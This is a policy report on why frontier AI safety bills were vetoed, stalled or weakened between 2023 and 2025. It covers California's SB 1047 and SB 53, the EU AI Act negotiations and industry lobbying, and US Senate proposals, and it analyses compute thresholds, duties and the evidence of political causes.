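# Why frontier AI safety bills failed or were weakened, 2023 to 2025

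## What the bills would have required, and how to tell whether one was weakened

Frontier AI safety bills would place legal duties on the developers of the most capable general AI models, to prevent deaths or damage on a very large scale. Between 2023 and 2025, legislators and governments proposed such rules in California, New York, Washington, London and Brussels. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the best-known bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Congress passed no comparable law, and the British government promised a bill that it did not introduce. The European Union and New York did pass laws, as did California a year after the veto, but bargaining had removed or softened some of the duties first proposed.

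### Frontier models and catastrophic harm

A frontier model is a general AI model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of the AI developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind, instead defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The definition covers models that "could" be dangerous because developers cannot reliably predict which abilities will emerge from training, so a rule that required proof of danger would come too late for the first dangerous model. Models can also spread beyond their developer's control. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers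 in February 2023, and within a week users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several websites in breach of Meta's terms.

The harms in these bills are correspondingly large. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Both exclude harm from information that people could already find elsewhere. Neither addresses biased hiring software or copyright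 disputes, which fall under other laws.

### Why legislators counted computation

A statute has to define which models it covers, and Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their own definition was too loose for that purpose. One option they raised was a training compute threshold, which brings a model under the law once the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it passes a fixed figure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 operations for its reporting rules. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, once its training compute passes 10^25 operations.

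According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 operations would therefore take roughly 53,000 such chips for a week, or about 4,000 for three months, and 10^26 would take ten times as many. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost at about $7 million for the smaller run and $70 million for the larger, counting only chip rental for the final training run and assuming a low rental price. Anderljung and colleagues had put 10^26 at nearly $100 million or more. The difference could matter legally because SB 1047's threshold was a training cost above $100 million as well as more than 10^26 operations. That cost was based on the average market price of cloud computing when training began, regardless of what the developer actually paid. If market prices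 were as low as Heim and Koessler assumed, a run just above 10^26 would have fallen below the cost threshold.

Legislators have practical reasons to base a threshold on training compute. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, in time to take precautions, but can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model to test. Cloud providers can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design. Cutting compute to stay below the threshold usually means building a weaker model, and because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small start-ups. The evidence linking compute to ability comes from scaling laws, the experimental finding that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error. Lower error tends to go with greater ability.

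Each step in that reasoning is only approximate, however. Harm depends on who wants to cause it and how well society can defend itself, as well as on what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should only pick out models for closer scrutiny, and that tests of the model should generally decide which safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly treats compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, though one that is easy to measure.

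Bargaining also influences the choice of figure. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reports that the EU's threshold of 10^25 was a midpoint between demands for 10^24 and 10^26, though its account rests partly on a podcast.

### From a published plan to a licence

The lightest of the main duties is to publish a safety protocol, a written plan for testing a model and limiting severe harm. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish such a plan and follow it. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no particular standard for the plan's contents. Developers can therefore comply with either a thin plan or a demanding one.

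A duty to report incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, is more demanding, and how much officials learn depends on the deadline and on which events must be reported. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours and covered events that raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and most of its incident categories apply only after harm has occurred.

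SB 1047 would have required an independent auditor to check every year from 2026 whether the developer had done what it was supposed to do. An audit is less useful if the developer's plan is vague, because even a scrupulous auditor will find few breaches of it.

Liability for harm works through the courts, usually after the event. A developer whose carelessness contributed to a catastrophe would have to pay for it, which gives the company a reason to take precautions that the law doesn't list. The scope of this liability depends heavily on how a bill words causation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that New York's RAISE Act, then still a proposal, set a narrower standard under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A fine for a missed report differs from liability for harm because it falls due even when nobody is hurt, and it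 may be tiny compared with the damage a model could do.

Testing before release constrains a developer most when a bad result bars the release. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But a bare duty to test leaves open, for example, whether a developer must test the model with its safeguards, without them, or both. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what leading developers had published and found that they rarely did both. Testing with safeguards shows how well the protections hold, while testing without them shows what an attacker could do after getting past them or stealing the weights. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded version. Outside evaluators also worked mostly with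 safeguarded versions.

A licensing requirement is the heaviest duty, because the developer may not proceed until a regulator agrees. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model above a compute threshold. During training, the regulator would specify the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would allow release only if the results met the requirements. *Certified Safe* names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the public supporters of approval regulation. It also acknowledges two serious difficulties, which are that reliable experiments for many of the requirements do not yet exist and that a company could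 quietly use an unapproved model in-house. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023.

SB 1047 did not create a state licensing regime, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, although critics sometimes described it in those terms. Most bills combine several duties, and the ranking of those duties is rough because a strict audit of a detailed plan may constrain a company more than a liability clause that no court is likely to apply.

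### The promises companies had already made

By the time most of these bills came to a vote, the leading companies had already made public promises without legal force, which stood as the alternative to a statute. In July 2023, seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments to the White House. The text, archived in the policy database AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), includes security testing before release, partly by independent experts, and public reports on what systems can and cannot do. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that where the pledges mentioned particular systems, they meant models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, so those pledges did not cover products already on sale.

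Companies made further agreements that November at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in England. The more detailed promises came at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China and Mistral of France, signed the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also committed "not to develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

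On paper, that last promise goes further than a duty to publish a plan. But each company set its own thresholds, with outside advice, and could revise its approach as long as it explained why. Nobody could fine a company for breaking the promise. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize-winning computer scientist, welcomed the pledges in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Even a light statute can therefore make a difference. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* credits SB 53 with turning a patchwork of self-regulation into concrete duties with penalties, for roughly five to eight companies.

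### Five measures of dilution

A bill is diluted when it loses strength from one version to the next. It can be weakened by changing who is covered, what they must do, who checks compliance, what the penalty is, or when the law takes effect. The two versions of an invented bill below differ on all five.

| Measure | As introduced | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every developer of a model above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations with yearly revenue over $500 million |
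| Duties | Test before release, and withhold a model that fails | Publish a safety protocol |
| Outside checking | Independent audit every year | Developer certifies its own compliance |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million |
| Start date | On signature | Two years after signature |

Some of these cuts are larger than they look. For the smallest company still covered, the maximum penalty falls from 2 per cent of a year's revenue to 0.2 per cent. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If that pace held, the compute used to train the largest models would grow about sixteenfold during the two-year wait.

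A bill's amendments seldom all weaken it or all strengthen it. According to the committee's analysis of SB 53, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed an audit requirement that was to begin in 2030. But the bill also became stricter in one respect. Its casualty threshold was more than 100 people in an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and more than 50 in the later text. There is no formula for weighing one change against another, and some narrowing only fixes a clumsy definition. Whether a cut was wise and who brought it about are separate questions.

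### Evidence of a political cause

Suppose a trade association campaigned against the audit in the invented bill, and the audit then disappeared. Timing is the first thing to check. If the committee had settled on the cut before the association or its members raised the matter, the campaign did not cause it. If they raised it first, that alone is weak evidence that the campaign caused the cut, because dozens of groups make requests in the last weeks of a legislative session, and almost any amendment will follow a request from one of them.

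Text traceable to one party's request is stronger evidence. If the association's letter proposed an oddly worded exemption and the same wording appears in the amended bill, coincidence is unlikely, though the drafters may have wanted the change anyway. Occasionally the official record links amendments to opponents' objections. The Assembly committee wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns" and then listed the changes. That is good evidence that opponents as a group had an effect, but it does not establish which opponent obtained which change, since five business associations were either opposing the bill or demanding amendments.

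Comparing similar bills that had different outcomes can help separate causes that occur together, and California's SB 1047 and SB 53 allow such a comparison. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Both bills had the same governor and the same sponsoring senator, Scott Wiener, so SB 53's lighter duties are a plausible reason for the different result. Other things also differed. A working group convened by Newsom published recommendations between the two bills, and SB 53 had Anthropic's support.

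A politician's stated reason for opposing a bill is, by itself, weak evidence of their motive. Someone who vetoes a bill can pick the most presentable of several motives, and can object to almost any regulation on the grounds that it would harm innovation. A company can likewise cite a sincere worry about start-ups when it also wants to avoid the cost of an audit. A stated reason deserves more weight if the speaker held it before the bill appeared, or stuck to it even when doing so hurt them politically. Later conduct is another check. If a governor vetoes one bill, citing its audit clause, and the next year signs another with the same clause, the audit probably does not explain the veto.

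## The European Union in 2023: rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act negotiations

The European Union settled its rules for the most capable AI models in December 2023, nine months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, had to agree on them with the directly elected Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments vote. The three institutions work out the final text in a closed negotiation called a trilogue. Most of what outsiders know about the AI Act trilogue comes from leaked drafts, freedom-of-information requests and officials who spoke to reporters, and some of the fullest accounts come from critics of the industry.

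### From regulating uses to regulating models

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI by use, banning a few uses, setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and leaving most others alone. General-purpose models did not fit that scheme because the same model could write poems or screen job applicants.

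The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) traces how the Council tried to fit general-purpose AI into the Act. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021, proposed that the Act should cover general-purpose AI only when someone put it to a regulated use. In 2022 the French presidency proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in a high-risk system, though eighteen months later France asked for nearly the opposite. The Czech presidency, which followed the French one, wanted such AI to meet every high-risk requirement.

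OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament was still working out its position. In March 2023, the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in charge of the bill, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to treat any system that could write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, objected that this would catch many harmless activities, and Parliament dropped the idea. Parliament instead gave foundation models their own duties in a new Article 28b, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* recounts.

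Parliament adopted that version on 14 June 2023. It covered foundation models of every size. Before release, developers would have had to show that they had dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The article called for independent experts to help with testing and for developers to register their models in an EU database. Developers of text and image generators would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Stanford researchers compared existing models with these requirements and found that most developers fell well short.

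### Two tiers, and the governments that rejected them

The negotiators soon moved away from treating all foundation models alike. By the trilogue meeting of 24 October, according to Taylor Wessing, they were close to agreeing on two tiers, with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most powerful. Spain, which then held the presidency, put this into a draft on 5 November. Under the draft, all developers would document what their models could and could not do, and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers in the upper tier would also register their models, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. The main open question was who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted to give the Commission 18 months to define it, while Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself.

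Four days later, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in a "non-paper", an unofficial EU discussion document. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed a two-tier approach. The only mandatory element was a model card, a short document that explains how a model works and what its limits are, with details such as its number of parameters and the results of bias studies and security tests. A new governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could create them later, but only after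 an impact assessment and if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules over an observation period and failed to correct the breaches.

The governments opposed tiers even though the upper tier would have applied mainly to American companies and spared the smaller European ones. According to The Decoder, a German technology news site, they feared that if strict rules bound only the large providers, customers might trust the smaller European ones less and switch to competitors. A start-up that hoped to build a frontier model would also have expected to reach the upper tier eventually.

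On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept two tiers and replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". But according to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, the most powerful models would have faced only an additional, non-binding code of conduct. Even Voss, who had thought the earlier high-risk plan too broad, said that Parliament could not accept the three countries' proposal. The final round began on 6 December with a 22-hour session that ended without a deal. The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 to 9 December, with binding duties for both tiers.

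### What the Act requires

The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give companies that build on the model the information they need. The developer must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers who release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from the first two requirements.

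Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk. Once a model passes the threshold of 10^25 operations, its developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, for instance because it has a very large number of users, and may change the threshold as technology advances.

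The developer of such a model must test it, including by having people try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (a new department of the Commission), and secure the model and the hardware it runs on, but does not need a licence. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that these duties also apply to developers outside the EU, and that open models lose their exemption once they cross the threshold.

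| Measure | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All foundation models | All foundation models | All general-purpose models, with a stricter tier above 10^25 operations |
| Duties | Reduce foreseeable risks, test, document, register | Publish a model card | Documentation and copyright duties for all; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security in the stricter tier |
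| Outside checking | Independent experts take part in testing | A governance body could check the cards | The AI Office can demand information and run its own tests; developers may test in-house |
| Penalties | Up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover | None at first | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Start date | Two years after entry into force | None given | One year after entry into force for the duties, two years for fines |

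The Act was weaker than Parliament's version mainly in which models it covered and what it required of developers. A developer whose model falls below the threshold must document the model and deal with copyright, but no longer has to identify and reduce the model's risks. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying in Brussels, concluded that most of Parliament's binding obligations had been removed. That is right for the great majority of models, since by the group's own count only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded the threshold at the time, but it poorly describes the rules for models above the threshold. The maximum fine was higher than in Parliament's text, and the duties were due to start a year earlier.

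Two days after the deal, the French start-up Mistral AI released Mixtral, a model below the threshold that rivalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks despite being much smaller. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) used the release to argue that the Act should have set basic safety standards for all such models.

Some of this narrowing came from Parliament, which had given up uniform duties by 24 October, more than two weeks before the three governments rejected the Spanish draft. The Act's main loss compared with that draft was compulsory auditing. The Act kept the systemic-risk assessment and, as Parliament wanted, defined the most powerful models in its own text.

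### What the American companies asked for

American technology companies had pressed for lighter rules long before November. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that it should regulate the risk of applications rather than the technology, and OpenAI had made the same argument before it released ChatGPT. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might have to stop operating in Europe if it could not comply, but he soon withdrew the remark, as The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) reported.

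Industry had extensive access to legislators and officials. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that MEPs had registered in 2023 by mid-October, 185 of them with companies or trade associations. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held that year, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society groups. The busiest month in Parliament was March, when Benifei and Tudorache made their high-risk proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, but its figures come from public registers. They show who got meetings but provide little evidence of who changed legislators' minds.

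Position papers that the group obtained from the Swedish government are more informative. In September, Google asked for rules only on the most capable foundation models, and only when someone deployed them for high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the format of the negotiators' working document, with an extra column for its preferred wording. On 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan for a top tier, Microsoft asked negotiators to regulate only the most capable models. Google instead asked them to reject the top tier.

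The Act resembles Microsoft's position in concentrating the heavier duties on the most capable models and letting developers test in-house. But the US government had also suggested, in August, that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent, and the three European governments later wanted no binding audits. Because these governments also favored looser requirements, the resemblance does not establish that Microsoft obtained either change.

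### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

Mistral was barely six months old when France turned against the Spanish draft. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a French parliamentary inquiry that he and his co-founders had started it on 28 April 2023, with about fifteen people, to counter an emerging American oligopoly (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy, just over two months after the company was founded, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Mistral also attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another start-up at that dinner, wrote afterwards that within a week the state had announced something based on what he had said.

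Mistral's closest link to the French state was Cédric O, Macron's minister for digital affairs until May 2022. He co-founded Mistral in April 2023, held shares in it and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the chairman's introduction in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). As a minister in 2022, O had called for more regulation, even if European rules ended up differing from American ones. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that Parliament's text would damage European competitiveness, and in October he said that the Act could "kill" Mistral. His change of position coincided with his new financial interest, but ChatGPT had also been released in the meantime. In 2026, when he was running a different AI company, he still told the inquiry that regulation always comes too late and that Europe needs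 strong companies of its own.

Corporate Europe Observatory writes that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues and that French senators criticised his conflict of interest. Its article attributes great influence to him but does not identify a meeting between him and a minister.

The German company Aleph Alpha's contacts with government are better documented. Between June and November 2023 it had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's retreat in August. In October he appeared on a panel with Habeck and said that there was no need to regulate the underlying technology, only its uses. Habeck warned at the same event that very large companies could cope with the Act while smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha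 might struggle. The German government was also a prospective customer. The state of Baden-Württemberg already used the company's software, and the federal digital minister wanted to do the same.

Mistral denied that it opposed all regulation. In a public statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2023), Mensch compared a foundation model to the programming language C, arguing that governments ban malware written in C but not C itself. He told TIME that rules for applications were the only enforceable kind and the only way to stop American companies from capturing the regulator. By his account, Mistral wanted the Act to return to regulating uses, as the Commission had proposed in 2021. That would still have freed Mistral's own product from binding duties.

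Critics rejected the comparison with a programming language. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, pointed out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, so a model is already a product. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) argued that the three governments' plan would move the cost of compliance and liability from a few model developers to the thousands of small companies and public agencies that use the models. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, for example, can check how the tool performs but cannot inspect or change how the underlying model is trained.

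### Why small companies had such large allies

The Council's voting rules explain part of the three governments' power. A law needs the votes of at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the population can block it. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 per cent between them, so they needed only one more country. Time was also short, because Spain's presidency ended in December and the European elections of June 2024 could have delayed the Act by a year.

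Mistral and Aleph Alpha could also argue that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on foreign AI, which no American company could argue with conviction. Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, reconstructs the negotiations stage by stage and attributes the retreat to local companies' better access, greater credibility and closer fit with European values. In Wang's account, EU legislators had resisted the American lobbying until June 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory disagrees and counts Parliament's retreat from the high-risk plan that spring as a success for the American companies. Voss's objection is a plausible alternative explanation for that retreat, so both views remain uncertain.

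But the French and German governments had their own reasons to listen. Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions" in June, and in August Germany promised to almost double its public funding for AI research, to nearly €1 billion. Ministers from the three countries met in Rome in late October, and their press release included a phrase about reducing "unnecessary administrative burdens" that reappeared almost word for word in their November paper. The three governments had therefore been preparing for at least ten days before their apparently sudden change of position in Brussels on 9 November. Lobbying by the two companies probably strengthened a policy that their governments already favoured, and provided an example that made it persuasive. It is impossible to know whether France would have reversed its 2022 position without Mistral.

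In February 2024, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral and a deal to offer Mistral's models on its cloud service, which raised suspicion of another motive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP who had worked on the Act, said the story about protecting European start-ups seemed to have been a front. A French finance ministry official denied that France had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf (Reuters, *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says*, 2024). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said that the talks with Mistral had taken "some months of work". *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) concluded that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied. The overlap weakens Mistral's claim to have been an independent counterweight to the American companies, but it is not evidence that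 Microsoft directed the lobbying or that French officials knew of the talks.

The companies did not get what they had asked for, since the Act regulates models as well as uses, in two tiers and with fines. They could accept the result because the costly duties began at a level of computation that neither had reached. The exemption for open models also suited Mistral, which had given its first models away. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis credited "significant improvements on the finish line". Benifei told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that Parliament had been right not to weaken the rules on systemic risk despite "legitimate but strong lobbying". In March 2025 Mensch still called the regulation premature but "in a workable state" (Bertuzzi, 2025). Four months later, Mistral joined other European companies in asking the Commission to pause the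 Act for two years.

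## The US Congress, 2023 to 2025: federal safety proposals that did not pass

Between 2023 and 2025, US senators put forward five main proposals on the safety of advanced AI. Three would have placed binding duties on developers, and no committee voted on any of them. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which got furthest, would have given an existing government institute a permanent basis in law so that it could develop voluntary standards, and would have imposed no duties. The Act failed in December 2024 despite support from both parties and from industry.

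| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main duty on developers | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework, September 2023 | Blumenthal (Democrat), Hawley (Republican) | Obtain a licence | Published outline |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, April 2024 | Cantwell (Democrat), Young (Republican) | None | Committee approval and a place on the Senate calendar |
| Senate AI roadmap, May 2024 | Schumer, Heinrich (Democrats), Rounds, Young (Republicans) | None | Advice to committees |
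| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Romney, Moran (Republicans), Reed, Hassan (Democrats), King (independent) | Test before release, which an official could then forbid | Referral to committee |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Submit models to government testing | Referral to committee |

A federal bill lapses unless the Senate and the House of Representatives both pass it in identical words within a two-year Congress. When a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to a committee. The committee's chair decides whether to schedule a markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full Senate. Most bills never get a markup. All three AI bills in the table went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington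 State, chaired it in 2024, when Ted Cruz of Texas was its senior Republican. Cruz became chair in January 2025.

### A licensing plan without a bill

In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, proposed a framework for licensing AI developers. The framework, which Blumenthal's office published, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before release, control the quality and use of its data, and report incidents. The body could audit companies that applied for a licence. People could also sue a developer whose system breached their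 privacy or civil rights or harmed them in other ways.

The plan outlined what Congress should do but contained no compute threshold, fine amount or timetable, so a committee had nothing to amend or vote on. That is enough to explain why it went no further, without assuming that the companies campaigned against it. *Certified Safe* records that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported approval regulation, although a company risks little by endorsing a licence whose terms nobody has written.

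### Schumer's forums and roadmap

Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader, controlled the Senate's schedule. In the autumn of 2023, he and three colleagues from both parties held nine "AI Insight Forums". More than 150 people from companies, universities and civil society took part, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate Group's Roadmap Is Call to Action on AI Innovation* (2024) lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia among them. After the second forum, Schumer said in *Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan AI Insight Forum* that everyone present had agreed that government must be involved. The eighth forum dealt with long-term risks, including what Schumer's office called "doomsday scenarios".

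The Senate AI Working Group published its 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 15 May 2024. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024), in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*, noted that it did not "even contemplate" a comprehensive AI law. The roadmap called for spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, its most definite figure. On severe risks, the senators mostly left questions to committees, such as how to define artificial general intelligence more clearly and how likely and dangerous it was. They also wanted a way to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons data. The roadmap left open whether frontier developers should have any new duties.

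Schumer defended this approach a few days before the roadmap appeared, saying that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" and that committees would turn the ideas into separate bills. A small bill on one subject is easier to agree on than a comprehensive one, and committees have the staff and experience to draft it. But each bill needed its own markup and Senate floor time, with less than six months left before the election. National Journal accurately headlined its article *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*. The reliance on committees was deliberate, and it is the main reason the forums produced no safety bill of their own.

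Frank Torres, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, thought the companies had shaped the blueprint, which he told Roll Call was "weighted heavily towards industry" (*Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour*, 2024). The emphasis on spending and the guest list both fit that view. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of only two people the senators invited to more than one forum. But critics of the industry also attended, and, as in Brussels, access alone does not prove influence.

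### The Romney group's power to stop a release

Senators Mitt Romney of Utah, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine had already sent Schumer's group a much more specific plan for federal oversight of frontier models to guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Reed, gives 17 May as the deadline for comments on the framework. Schumer's group published its roadmap two days before that deadline.

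The senators, now joined by Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) on 19 December 2024. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

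Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to run an evaluation that the office designed and send it the results. The evaluation would have measured how much the model added to a "baseline risk", the harm a person could do without it. The head of the office could then have opened a review lasting up to 90 days and forbidden the release if the developer had not reduced the risks sufficiently. The developer could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Commerce Secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and other breaches would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

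This was close to a licence, but weaker, because the office could choose which models to review and a developer would not have needed its approval for every release. The bill also limited the evaluations to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so the office could not have required tests for a model's tendency to escape human control.

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction. That Congress ended fifteen days later, on 3 January 2025, when Romney also retired from the Senate. No committee could have dealt with so large a bill in that time. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress" in ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The late introduction explains why the bill failed in 2024,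 but not why the senators took more than seven months to turn their framework into legislation.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act and Biden's order

The Future of AI Innovation Act arose because a later president could cancel President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It also led to the US AI Safety Institute, a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for testing models and writing guidance. In July 2024, the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal the order. MeriTalk reported that the institute's future was doubtful unless Congress wrote it into law.

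In April, Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who was also in Schumer's group, had introduced a bill to do that. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 Section-by-Section Summary*, the institute would test models and help companies and agencies develop voluntary standards. The bill gave NIST no new enforcement power. It also provided for research prizes, public datasets and a study of federal rules that impeded AI. By the end of the year it had nine sponsors, four of them Republicans. More than 45 companies, technology groups and safety advocates urged the Senate to pass it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*.

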